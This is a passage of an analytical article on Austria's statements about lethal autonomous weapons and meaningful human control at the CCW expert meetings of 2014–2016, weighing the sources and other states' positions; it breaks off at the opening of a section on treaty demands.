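# Thomas Hajnoczi and Austria's statements on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2014–2016

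## The Geneva meetings, Hajnoczi's role and the surviving record

Between 2014 and 2016, governments met three times at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that could select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats called these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), though they had not agreed on a definition. Campaigners against them preferred "killer robots". Austria spoke at all three meetings. Its delegation argued that people must keep meaningful human control over such weapons, and in 2015 it submitted a working paper on that idea. Thomas Hajnoczi was Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva throughout this period.

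### A framework treaty that runs on consensus

The meetings took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with general provisions and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. In May 2014 it had five protocols and 117 member states, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2014), a briefing sheet from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that was pressing for a ban on autonomous weapons. By April 2016 the CCW had 123 member states.

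Protocol IV of 1995 outlawed blinding lasers before any armed force had fielded them, and delegates often cited it as proof that the CCW could act early. The parallel is imperfect because a blinding laser is one kind of device with one effect, whereas in 2014 France and the United States thought it premature even to define an autonomous weapon, according to Boulanin and Grip in *Humanitarian arms control*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

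CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can stop a proposal. Governments that wanted stronger rules had twice negotiated treaties outside the CCW. After its members settled for a weak landmine protocol in 1996, Canada opened a separate process that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same after the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch recalled both cases in her *Report on Activities* (2016), the last of three reports she wrote as the campaign's coordinator, one after each expert meeting. She did so because states could again negotiate outside the CCW if the talks on autonomous weapons stalled.

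### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Autonomous weapons first came before governments as a human rights question. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons in an April 2013 report, according to the Arms Control Association. He presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013.

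Austria was one of twenty states that replied in the debate that day. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), it was Austria's first public statement on the subject in a multilateral forum. Several of the twenty, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take the matter up, but Wareham did not list Austria among them.

In October 2013 sixteen states backed that move at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. France's disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting the following month, said he would propose a mandate. The members adopted one on 15 November 2013 by consensus, which meant that any one of them could have blocked it. It provided for a four-day informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS.

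### Three meetings without power to negotiate

| Dates | Chair | States attending |
|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 |

The attendance figures come from Wareham's reports, and the first figure, 87, is slightly uncertain. She got it from the UN unit that services the convention, but elsewhere in the same report she counted 86 governments (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). She used 87 in her later reports.

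All three meetings followed much the same plan. Delegations first made general statements. Some 30 states did so in 2014, when Austria spoke sixth, and 35 did so in 2016. Outside experts then introduced sessions on technical, legal, ethical and military issues, and delegations commented or asked them questions.

These meetings could not produce a treaty. The 2015 mandate allowed participants to discuss the subject and required the chair to report to the next annual meeting of CCW members "under his or her own responsibility". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces it in full. The 2014 mandate was almost identical. The annual meeting decided whether and in what form the discussions would continue, and in November 2014 and November 2015 it agreed to another informal week.

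The third meeting, in 2016, had slightly more authority. Its mandate, as given on UNODA's page for that year, let participants agree by consensus on recommendations for the CCW's Fifth Review Conference that December. They recommended that states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW's formal type of working group.

Delegations at these meetings therefore did not negotiate treaty text. They could state their positions, try to shape the chair's report and argue for a stronger mandate next time. They could also call for a ban, as five states did in 2014, but they could not put one to a decision there.

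### Critical functions and meaningful human control

The participants needed a way to discuss autonomy without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered one on the opening day in 2014. Its statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), focused on a weapon's "critical functions", which it listed as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Selecting and attacking matter most in the debate. The ICRC's concern covers a weapon that does both unaided, even if it relies on existing technology, but not a drone that flies itself to an area and waits for a remote operator to pick the target and fire.

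The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the phrase's history. A group of experts meeting in Berlin had already warned of the loss of "human control" in 2010, and the US Department of Defense used the words in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36 added "meaningful" in a commentary on British military policy, then promoted the idea in briefing papers for CCW delegates.

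Article 36 used "meaningful human control" to mean control over each individual attack. As the phrase spread, speakers tended to leave out the reference to individual attacks, and UNIDIR pointed to the resulting confusion over whether the control applied to the weapon system, its critical functions or every attack. People also disagreed about what "control" required. Some thought a human operator had to take each decision to attack, while others thought a reliable and predictable design could be enough, with nobody approving individual targets. The two readings permit quite different weapons, so a government that uses the phrase reveals little unless it also explains what the human must do.

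UNIDIR did not think the vagueness made the phrase unusable. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already contains concepts that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". But the institute thought states would need a shared understanding of how control works in practice before they could base a legal rule on the phrase.

### Hajnoczi's post and his delegation

Hajnoczi presented his credentials as Austria's permanent representative in Geneva in April 2013, shortly before the first debate on autonomous weapons. UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to Director-General* (2013) outlines his earlier career. He had a doctorate in law from the University of Vienna and had joined the diplomatic service in 1978, working on disarmament. He later ran the foreign ministry's disarmament department, became ambassador to Norway in 1999,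 directed international security policy in Vienna from 2003 to 2008 and then represented Austria at the Council of Europe.

Elisabeth Tichy-Fisslberger presented her credentials as Hajnoczi's successor in December 2017, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2017). A biographical note that the health charity Medact published earlier that year describes him as still in office after July. He was therefore the permanent representative during all three expert meetings.

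He also had experience with weapons treaties negotiated outside the CCW. According to the European Leadership Network's profile, *Thomas Hajnoczi*, he led Austria's delegations to the negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty and, after the expert meetings, on the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. That experience may have influenced his view of autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence of what he said about them.

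Hajnoczi's link to Austria's statements at the expert meetings is indirect. The closest official document is the United Nations' *List of participants* (2014) for the CCW's annual meeting of 13–14 November 2014. It lists "Tomas Hajnoczi", without the first h, at the top of the Austrian entry as ambassador, permanent representative and head of delegation. It then lists his deputy Karl Prummer, the counsellor Caroline Wörgötter and two colonels, one from the defence ministry in Vienna and one from the mission in Geneva. No such list has been found for the three expert meetings.

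Hajnoczi may not have led the delegation every time. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *List of participants* (2016) shows that Prummer headed the Austrian team when the treaty's members met in Geneva in September 2016.

It is even harder to establish who wrote the statements. Alexander Kmentt was the foreign ministry's director for disarmament from 2011 to 2016, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), which marks Kmentt's own arrival in the Geneva post. Kmentt's department in Vienna, the mission's staff or Hajnoczi himself could have drafted the statements. A text headed "Austria" establishes the Austrian government's position, but not that Hajnoczi wrote it or read it out.

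### What each kind of record can show

The delegation's own texts are the best evidence of the Austrian position. Boulanin and Grip cite two from the first expert meeting, an opening statement of 13 May 2014 and a closing statement of 16 May. For 2015 there are an opening statement and the working paper. A speaker may depart from a prepared statement. Hajnoczi's *Statement by Austria* (2013), his address to the members of the Mine Ban Treaty on 2 December 2013, carries the usual warning, "Check against delivery".

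That address also has his name and title on its cover, so the Austrian mission did sometimes identify its speaker. In their footnotes, Boulanin and Grip name Biontino for Germany, Simon-Michel for France and a Czech delegate, J. Mazal, but they cite Austria's statements on autonomous weapons only by country.

The indexes of statements have the same gap. UNODA's French-language index for April 2015 lists "Autriche" in the opening debate, with a link to a text but no speaker's name. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, an index by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, has no Austrian name either. The programme's page for the annual meeting that November, *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, includes the names of the French, Irish, Italian and Japanese ambassadors, but the entry for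 Austria's statement has only the country's name.

An index can also omit a speech altogether. Reaching Critical Will lists Austria as speaking on 17 April 2015, in the session on the way ahead, but UNODA has no Austrian entry for that session. Austria probably spoke without handing in a text. Every state in UNODA's list for the session has a text beside its name, and ten other states, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States, appear only in Reaching Critical Will's list. UNODA's index also has a column for audio, and a recording of the week, if one survives, would be the most direct way to find out who spoke for Austria.

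The campaigners' detailed summaries are often the only record of remarks without a text. Wareham worked from the posted statements and from notes that lawyers, students and campaigners took in the room. The summaries contain small errors. In her *Report on Activities* (2015), Wareham wrote that 18 states showed interest in meaningful human control in the opening debate, but her footnote names 19, and one of them, Greece, is missing from her list of speakers.

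The larger difficulty is that the authors wanted a ban and interpreted the debate with that aim in mind. Wareham wrote that for the campaign the phrase "meaningful human control" "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban", since a duty to keep control and a prohibition on weapons without it lead to the same result. Not all governments had accepted this. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among the states she recorded in 2014 as stressing meaningful human control, but none of them was calling for a ban. Her summaries are good evidence that Austria spoke and of the topic it raised. Where the exact wording matters, as on the question of a treaty, the delegation's text is the better source.

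The chairs' reports have the opposite weakness. Simon-Michel and Biontino had to reflect the discussions objectively, and neither was campaigning for a ban, but each wrote on his own responsibility and the result did not bind the participating states. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, the 2014 report notes that many delegations thought meaningful human control could be a useful notion. This is evidence of how far the idea had spread among delegations, but it cannot establish what Austria said, let alone its ambassador.

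## What Austria said and wrote about human control

Austria's argument is best documented for May 2014, when its delegation spoke in the opening debate and the closing session. Boulanin's *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (2016), a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, quotes two passages from the opening statement. Wareham gives the most detailed account of the rest, though she warned that her summaries were "thumbnail descriptions of what was said and not the complete record". Neither Boulanin nor Wareham names the delegate who spoke.

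### The opening statement, 13 May 2014

Austria told the meeting that governments could not ignore a development that was revolutionising warfare "before our eyes". It mentioned the questions that Heyns and the campaigners had raised, then said, in the words Boulanin quoted, that autonomous weapons differed from "traditional inert arms" because they could function with "a lesser degree of human manipulation and control, or none at all".

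Austria's description was broad. Some existing weapons need less human control than a rifle, such as the Phalanx, a gun system for close-in defence, and the Brimstone, a missile that needs no guidance from its operator after launch. Boulanin noted that some definitions of an autonomous weapon include both. Austria's wording would seem to include them too, although Austria gave no sign of wanting to outlaw them. Its description indicated a trend towards less human control but did not specify the minimum required.

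Austria's main legal worry was whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war. According to Wareham, it acknowledged "serious doubts" among lawyers and roboticists that they "can ever comply". Boulanin attributed these doubts to Austria itself, along with Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, but added that these states did not rule out compliance.

The delegation also asked who would be legally responsible for what the weapons did and wanted the discussion to cover their "philosophical and ethical dimensions". According to Boulanin and Grip, Austria raised two security concerns in the same statement. It feared that progress towards autonomous weapons would gradually weaken restraint in the use of force and make war more likely, and that the weapons could spread to irresponsible users such as terrorist groups.

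### Whether Austria wanted a definition

Wareham wrote in her summary that Austria described the need for common definitions as "premature", but Boulanin and Grip wrote in the SIPRI Yearbook that Austria and Germany thought a more substantive definition would be a desirable outcome of the meeting. Both accounts almost certainly refer to the opening statement. The Yearbook places the exchange in the technical session, but Wareham lists neither Austria nor Germany among the states that spoke there.

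Boulanin's later paper quotes Austria as saying that to "come closer to the most extensive agreed definition" of the subject "would be one desirable outcome". This makes it very unlikely that Austria considered all work on definitions premature. It may well have thought it too early to finish one, since "come closer" suggests a modest aim. Japan took a similar position on the same day, calling a common understanding of the weapons imperative but saying it might be too early to deliberate on a definition.

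Wareham may therefore have turned a remark about timing into an objection to working on a definition at all. The notes may also have confused Austria with France, which used the word "premature" about definitions at the same meeting. Either way, Austria was among the states that wanted progress towards a definition, and the Yearbook is the better guide to its position. However, the Yearbook's phrase "more substantive" is a paraphrase, and "most extensive agreed definition" could equally mean the widest definition that everyone would accept.

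### The closing session, 16 May 2014

Three days later, Austria spoke first in the closing session. Its main conclusion was that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed", because international law and ethics set boundaries. According to Wareham's summary, Austria then said that a number of delegations shared its position that weapons without meaningful human control violate international humanitarian law. This position let Austria identify the weapons it objected to without a technical definition. Wareham named Austria and Croatia among the many states that spoke of using meaningful human control as the basis for further action.

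In its opening statement, Austria had relayed doubts about whether machines could ever obey the law, which is a prediction about technology. It now made the stronger claim that a weapon was unlawful if people lacked meaningful control over it. This claim need not depend on how well the machine performs.

Wareham did not record Austria's reasoning. Austria may have thought that no machine could meet the legal standards without human help, so weapons without human control would break the law in practice. Or it may have thought that the law reserves certain decisions for people, however good the machine. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who addressed the meeting on 14 May, argued for the second view. According to Boulanin, Asaro held that humanitarian and human rights law implicitly require a human decision to use force. Boulanin presented this as support for the position of Austria and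 four other states, but he did not write that Austria relied on it. Because the requirement is only implicit, a government could reply that a commander's decision to launch the weapon satisfies it.

It is also uncertain what Austria thought people had to control. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* lists it with Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as a strong supporter of human control over individual attacks. This stricter reading of human control could exclude a weapon that a commander releases over a district to find and strike targets by itself. Wareham's summary of the closing statement does not mention individual attacks. Without the delegation's text, it is safer to credit Austria only with the general demand for human control.

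### Which of Austria's grounds would survive better machines

Doubt about legal compliance, taken alone, supports requiring human control only while the doubt is reasonable. The law of war obliges an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage and to take precautions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, explains why machines would have difficulty doing this. A soldier may recognise a civilian from tone of voice or body language, and the legal test of proportionality is what a reasonable commander would decide.

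The memorandum calls these human qualities "difficult to replicate" rather than impossible to replicate. If engineers did replicate them, the doubt would shrink, and the case for control based on it would weaken. The doubt is also weaker for some uses, such as a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, which seldom has to determine whether somebody is a civilian.

A doubt that may be temporary can still justify a permanent rule if nobody can reliably tell when the doubt has been resolved. Many states regard national legal reviews as the way to check new weapons, but Boulanin found no international standard for reviewing autonomous functions. Switzerland pointed out in 2015 that a proper assessment might require extensive experiments and considerable technical resources, which not every government has.

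The Mine Ban Treaty contains a fixed rule of this kind. Human Rights Watch and IHRC pointed out that it forbids antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off but not those a soldier detonates by remote control. Better sensors would not make a victim-activated mine lawful. Hajnoczi knew the treaty well, but Wareham's summaries of the 2014 statements contain no comparison to it.

The problem of responsibility depends less on how well the weapon works. Nobody can punish a weapon, and an operator who did not choose the target may escape direct liability. The doctrine of command responsibility covers commanders only if they could have prevented or punished the crime. A more accurate weapon would cause fewer unlawful deaths, but each one would still raise the same problem.

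Governments might instead solve the problem of responsibility by changing the law, for example by making commanders answerable for releasing a weapon they cannot control. Ireland and Sweden argued that states are already responsible for the weapons they use, however autonomous, although that does not put any individual on trial. Concern about responsibility could therefore persist even if the technology improved, and still disappear if the law changed. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, whose questions Austria had noted, Heyns considered that deployment might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". In the summary of its opening statement, Austria only asked who would be responsible.

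Austria's ethical objection gives the best support for a permanent requirement of human control. According to Boulanin, Austria was one of five states whose starting point was a refusal to delegate to a machine the decision to use force against a human being. Heyns had separated this objection from the legal one. He first asked how far engineers could program robots to comply with the law, then further objected that robots should not have power over human life and death. Human Rights Watch and IHRC concluded that, for states with this moral concern, no technical improvement would solve the problem.

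At the 2014 meeting, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin challenged the objection by arguing that ethically governed robots could reduce military and civilian casualties. If such robots worked, a government concerned only with legal compliance would have reason to welcome them, but one that refused on principle to let machines decide to kill would have to reject them and accept that more people might die as a result. Boulanin's qualification, "as a starting point", leaves open whether Austria would have rejected them even then.

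The ethical argument also applies to fewer weapons than Austria had described on the opening day, because it concerns force against people. It has little bearing on systems that intercept missiles or destroy unoccupied equipment. Austria would have needed its legal arguments or security concerns to justify requiring human control over those systems too.

The security concerns are weak grounds for requiring human control. A remotely piloted aircraft also lets a government fight without risking its own soldiers, and a terrorist group can misuse a weapon that its members control completely. The concerns are better grounds for limiting who may acquire autonomous weapons, and they could grow as the technology improves, since cheap and reliable weapons are more attractive to governments and armed groups.

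### The statement and working paper of 2015

Before the second expert meeting, Biontino suggested that governments submit papers on their policies. According to Wareham, Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did so. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* lists Austria's working paper as *The concept of "meaningful human control"*, and UNODA's French index gives the same title in translation. Only Austria's paper had human control in its title. Chile's dealt with human rights and ethics, and the other three set out general national positions.

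A search found neither the full text of the Austrian paper nor any quotation from it. It is therefore unknown how Austria defined meaningful human control there, on what grounds it defended the idea, and what it required of the people who select and engage targets. The title shows that Austria considered the concept worth a paper of its own, but not that it had worked out a test for applying it.

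Boulanin's paper provides some indirect evidence that the Austrian paper did not contain a precise test for human control, such as the information an operator must have before an attack. In March 2016, eleven months after the meeting, he wrote that states had not yet elaborated "specific parameters" or proposed a threshold test. He had reviewed the official documents and the delegations' statements, and had interviewed officials, including Austrian representatives. None of those officials seemed willing to go beyond what their country had already said at the CCW. Boulanin would probably have mentioned a precise test if the Austrian paper had contained one. This is only an inference, because he was writing about states in general and may have overlooked the paper or found it too abstract.

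He also listed the questions that supporters of the concept still had to answer: what the control was for, how people would apply it and what would make it meaningful. Article 36's account of control, from April 2015, covered when, where and how people use a weapon, what or whom they use it against, and the effects. Suppose a commander chooses a stretch of road, a two-hour period and a type of military vehicle, then launches a weapon that finds and destroys matching vehicles without further instructions. The commander has decided on the time, the place and the type of target, but has not seen any of the vehicles. Neither Wareham's summaries nor Boulanin's quotations show whether Austria would have accepted that as meaningful control. *Filling the Empty Box*, a later essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), was still proposing what such a requirement should contain.

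Austria's general statement of 13 April 2015 is also known mainly from others' brief classifications. Wareham listed Austria among the states that expressed interest in meaningful human control. Boulanin counted it among those that welcomed the concept as a possible framework for discussing how to govern the weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC listed Austria, for both 2014 and 2015, among at least a dozen states that considered human control over the use of weapons necessary.

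A government can find a concept useful for discussion without accepting it as an obligation. Human Rights Watch and IHRC were calling for a ban and had reason to count supporters generously. In that passage they quoted Colombia, Croatia and Denmark but not Austria. But they compiled their figures from statements on the UN's website, so their 2015 entry for Austria probably rests on the general statement, the working paper or both. Their reading also fits the closing statement of 2014, in which Austria called weapons without such control contrary to the law. Austria therefore probably regarded human control as an obligation by 2015, though the details of that obligation are missing.

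### What remained open in April 2016

A search found no text of the passages on human control in Austria's April 2016 statement, so it is unclear whether the delegation refined its position at the third meeting. The delegates did have a clearer account of what "meaningful" was supposed to add. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

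The 2014 statements, as Wareham and Boulanin reported them, clearly support the first premise but do not address the second. An operator who approved every target on a screen within a second or two would satisfy a simple demand for human involvement. To exclude that case, Austria would have had to specify what the operator must understand and how much time the decision requires.

In 2024, Austria separated arguments that run together in the summaries from 2014. Its submission under General Assembly resolution 78/241 treated weapons as contrary to international humanitarian law if people cannot adequately explain, predict or control their effects. It cited human dignity as a separate reason to reject certain weapons that select and attack people, and it wanted meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons. These distinctions would answer several questions left open in Geneva,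 but Austria made them eight years after the last expert meeting, and they are not evidence of what its delegation meant there.

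## How other governments responded to the demand for human control

Few governments at the expert meetings argued openly against keeping people in control of weapons. Even Russia, which seldom revealed its own position, affirmed in 2015 the "unacceptability of losing control" over them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting it held that March, found broad agreement among government experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but less clarity beyond that. Delegations spent much of their time debating which adjective to use, but they also differed on what people would have to do to exercise that control.

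### The count of 13 April 2015

The most specific measure of support is Wareham's count from the opening debate of the second meeting, where 18 of the 32 states that spoke expressed interest in meaningful human control. Her footnote also names a nineteenth state, Greece, probably by mistake, since it is the only one of the 19 missing from her list of speakers. Greece did speak later in the week.

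The 18 states were a majority of the speakers but a fifth of the 90 states attending. China warned the next day that silent states were not necessarily in favour. A looser description of human control adds about three states to the count. Wareham reported that two-thirds of the speakers, or about 21, referred to "meaningful or effective or adequate" human control.

The 18 also wanted different things. Ecuador called for a ban. The Netherlands pointed out that many national weapons reviews already considered how predictable a weapon was under human control. Switzerland said the day after the debate that words such as "meaningful" and "effective" had "no meaning by themselves". France was not among the 18, yet it said it relied entirely on humans for decisions to fire. The count strongly suggests that the phrase had become common in Geneva, but it is poor evidence of how many governments would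 have accepted an obligation.

### The French and American objections

France called the concept of human control "too vague" in the opening debate and repeated the complaint on 14 April. It thought "autonomy" was more specific and suggested that delegates look at predictability. India said its doubts had deepened since 2014 because the meaning, purpose and implications of the phrase "human control" were unclear.

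In a background paper for the 2016 meeting, Article 36 accepted that "meaningful" was undefined but defended the word as a marker for a threshold that states still had to negotiate. Until they did, "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to begin the discussion, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to accept a legal duty whose content it cannot foresee. France's alternative also has a gap, since a weapon can behave predictably and still be impossible to recall once the situation changes.

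The United States already had its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ensuring such levels is one aim of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive. The head of the US delegation, Michael Meier (2015), explained in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the directive requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons and sets technical criteria for them.

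A year later, Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, gave two reasons for preferring that wording. He said that many delegations and experts found "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand, and that the United States shared this concern. He also said that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target".

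The first reason is weak, because "appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". The second is based on a real difference. If judgment during programming and testing counts, a weapon could choose its own targets in the field and still involve a good deal of human judgment. Israel came close to saying so in 2015. It thought it "safe to assume" that people would apply their judgment at every stage from research to deployment, since the weapons would operate as humans had designed and programmed them, which is true of nearly every weapon.

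The United States did not go as far. According to Wareham, it said in 2015 that a commander would have to consider many factors before using such a weapon. That would require human judgment before the weapon is released but leaves open whether a person must judge each attack that follows.

### The Swiss and Pakistani objections

In 2014 Switzerland asked what could constitute meaningful human control. By 2015 it was calling the concept "an ethical not legal issue", and in 2016 it submitted a working paper that proposed starting from compliance with international humanitarian law. According to Wareham, the paper focused on the tasks a weapon takes over. It covered any weapon that could wholly or partly take over a person's legally regulated tasks in using force, including force against property. Switzerland thought it premature to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable systems.

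New Zealand endorsed the Swiss approach, Canada praised its "value and utility", and Ireland and Russia showed interest in the definition. The approach had a diplomatic advantage because governments already accepted the law of war and did not have to agree on a new concept first. Switzerland did not abandon human control, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons* mentions later submissions on the need to ensure it.

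But if the main requirement is compliance with the law, human control is only a means of achieving it, and a machine that could comply unaided might not need human control. Austria's ethical objection to delegating decisions to kill would still apply to such a machine.

Article 36 had a different worry about relying on existing law. Commanders must make a legal judgment about each "attack", which can include several strikes on several targets. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons might encourage commanders to treat larger and larger operations as a single attack. Commanders would then make one broad judgment instead of many specific ones, and a weapon could pass a legal test that its use had weakened. The risk is plausible, though Article 36 conceded that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on such weapons.

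Pakistan objected because it wanted a prohibition. At the end of the 2014 meeting it said it would not be satisfied with the "vague" notion of meaningful human control instead. Wareham recorded this remark, yet wrote elsewhere in the same report that only India and the United States seemed hesitant about the idea. In 2016 Pakistan acknowledged that the term had "gained some traction". It said the term provided an approach to "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies" but did not meet the technological, legal and moral requirements.

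Article 36 had rejected that reading a year earlier in its *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015), telling delegates that it did not see the concept as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. It thought it would be very difficult to show that people could keep meaningful control over such weapons.

Other speakers used the phrase "meaningful human control" more permissively. Jai Galliott, an invited expert at the 2016 meeting, argued that humans could retain meaningful control even if they took no part in the decision to use lethal force. The Netherlands suggested a guide to good practice that would include keeping meaningful human control when armed forces deploy autonomous weapons. Pakistan, which wanted to outlaw these weapons, had reason to suspect that the term could help to legitimise them.

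### Article 36's key elements

The background paper of April 2016, which Richard Moyes prepared, was the fullest attempt to make the idea precise. It proposed four elements of human control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings
- human judgment and action in good time, with a chance to step in later
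- a system for holding people accountable

The first element partly answers the American point about development, since engineers have to build these qualities in. "Transparent" here means that the weapon's users can understand how it works.

The second element would require a commander to know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, including objects nobody intended it to hit, and how large an explosion it will cause. The commander would also need some knowledge of the civilians in the area. That information goes out of date, so a weapon that operates for a long time may need someone able to stop it. Accountability extends beyond the commander to the wider system that produces and maintains the technology.

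The list contains no thresholds. Article 36 gave the example of a weapon that attacks individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. This might be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, and at some point can no longer make a proper legal judgment. Article 36 did not say where that point lies. It thought that states had to work this out, and that existing law alone would not settle it.

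### Norway's example of weapons already in use

Two years earlier, Norway (2014) had described weapons it considered acceptable, telling the first meeting that some highly automatic weapons already in use operate within such "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits" that meaningful human control is assured. Wareham summarized Norway as saying almost the opposite, that human control over some existing weapons was limited, but the delegation's own text is the better source.

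On Norway's reasoning, a crew can have meaningful control over a ship's anti-missile gun even when there is no time to approve each shot. During an attack, the crew might switch the gun on for ten minutes and let it fire at fast objects approaching within two kilometres. They would still have meaningful control because they know what is likely to enter the area and can switch the gun off.

Suppose an army installs the same gun on a hill near a town and leaves it running for a month. Aircraft that nobody had in mind when the gun was switched on may come within range. The gun selects targets and fires exactly as it did at sea, but it no longer operates within the tight limits that led Norway to call it controlled.

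The line therefore depends on how people use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Norway, for example, defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that attacks without an operator intervening "and without meaningful human control", so the lack of intervention was not enough by itself. Article 36 later explained that the limits matter because, in a given environment, a larger area or a longer period makes the results harder to predict. It added that a large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a smaller area on land.

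The United Kingdom also accepted automatic defensive systems, and said in 2015 that a person was always involved in setting their parameters. Norway asked for more, because a person can set very wide parameters, but it gave no maximum area or time. Two governments could therefore agree about a ship's defensive gun and still disagree about a weapon that patrols empty desert for a day.

### From "could be useful" to "appropriate human involvement"

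The chairs' reports treated the phrase "meaningful human control" cautiously. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes Simon-Michel's draft report of May 2014, which said that "many interventions" stressed that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", while other delegations said that it required further study. Biontino, who had chaired the technical session that year, reported a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always remain, but no clear definition of "what this control should look like".

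Several states, including India, Cuba and the United States, commented on the draft of Biontino's own report on the 2015 meeting, but the delegations did not adopt it. The Arms Control Association's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) quotes Heyns as welcoming "an emerging consensus" that meaningful human control could help identify acceptable forms of autonomous weapons, but Wareham wrote that delegations did not all understand the concept the same way.

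When Biontino opened the 2016 meeting, he said delegations shared the view that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". The possibility of intervention is a lower standard than human control over each attack.

The recommendations of April 2016 carry more weight than the chairs' reports because they required consensus. Biontino held three rounds of informal consultations and issued three drafts before delegations accepted a fourth. Wareham attended the first round and asked for clear language on human control. Delegations instead agreed that views on "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force, and on delegating its use, were critically important. Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment.

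The compromise kept the American word "appropriate" but replaced "control" and "judgment" with "involvement". This is a weaker term, since an operator who blindly approves a computer's suggestion is still involved. The text also affirmed only that views on the subject were important, without requiring any human involvement. Even so, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) welcomed the topic later that year as one that could guide the next round of talks.

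### How much can be credited to Austria

Austria was one of several governments that pressed for human control from the first day. Germany called it "indispensable" in its 2014 opening statement, and Ireland said that control had to be effective, not just nominal. Article 36, the NGO that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", also counted Croatia, Norway and Switzerland among the strong supporters.

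If Austria had any influence of its own, it most likely came from its 2015 working paper. Wareham does not mention any other delegation citing the paper in her account of that year's meeting, but she describes several responding to the Swiss paper in 2016. This is only weak evidence that the Austrian paper had little effect, because her summaries are brief and delegates may have used it without naming it.

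She does record one government, Greece, following Austria by name. On 17 April 2015 Austria called for a formal Group of Governmental Experts and a thorough examination of legal questions, including meaningful human control. Greece supported Austria's proposal for the group and also wanted it to consider human control. This shows that Austria had some influence on how the talks should continue, but it doesn't show influence on what control should mean. The consultations on the 2016 recommendations were off the record, so it is not known whether Austria argued for the word "control" or readily accepted "involvement".

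## How far Austria was asking for a binding treaty

Austria has pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2018, but the surviving summaries of its statements at the three expert meetings in Hajnoczi's time contain no request for one. According to these summaries, Austria asked for more talks, then for a more formal body to hold them, and once for a halt to weapons programmes.

### Talks, a moratorium, a ban and a treaty

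Delegations in Geneva were considering several next steps. Continued talks committed nobody to a result. A moratorium would have paused work on the weapons, and a government could declare one on its own. A ban would have been permanent. A treaty could have made a ban binding on the states that joined, or limited the weapons without banning them.

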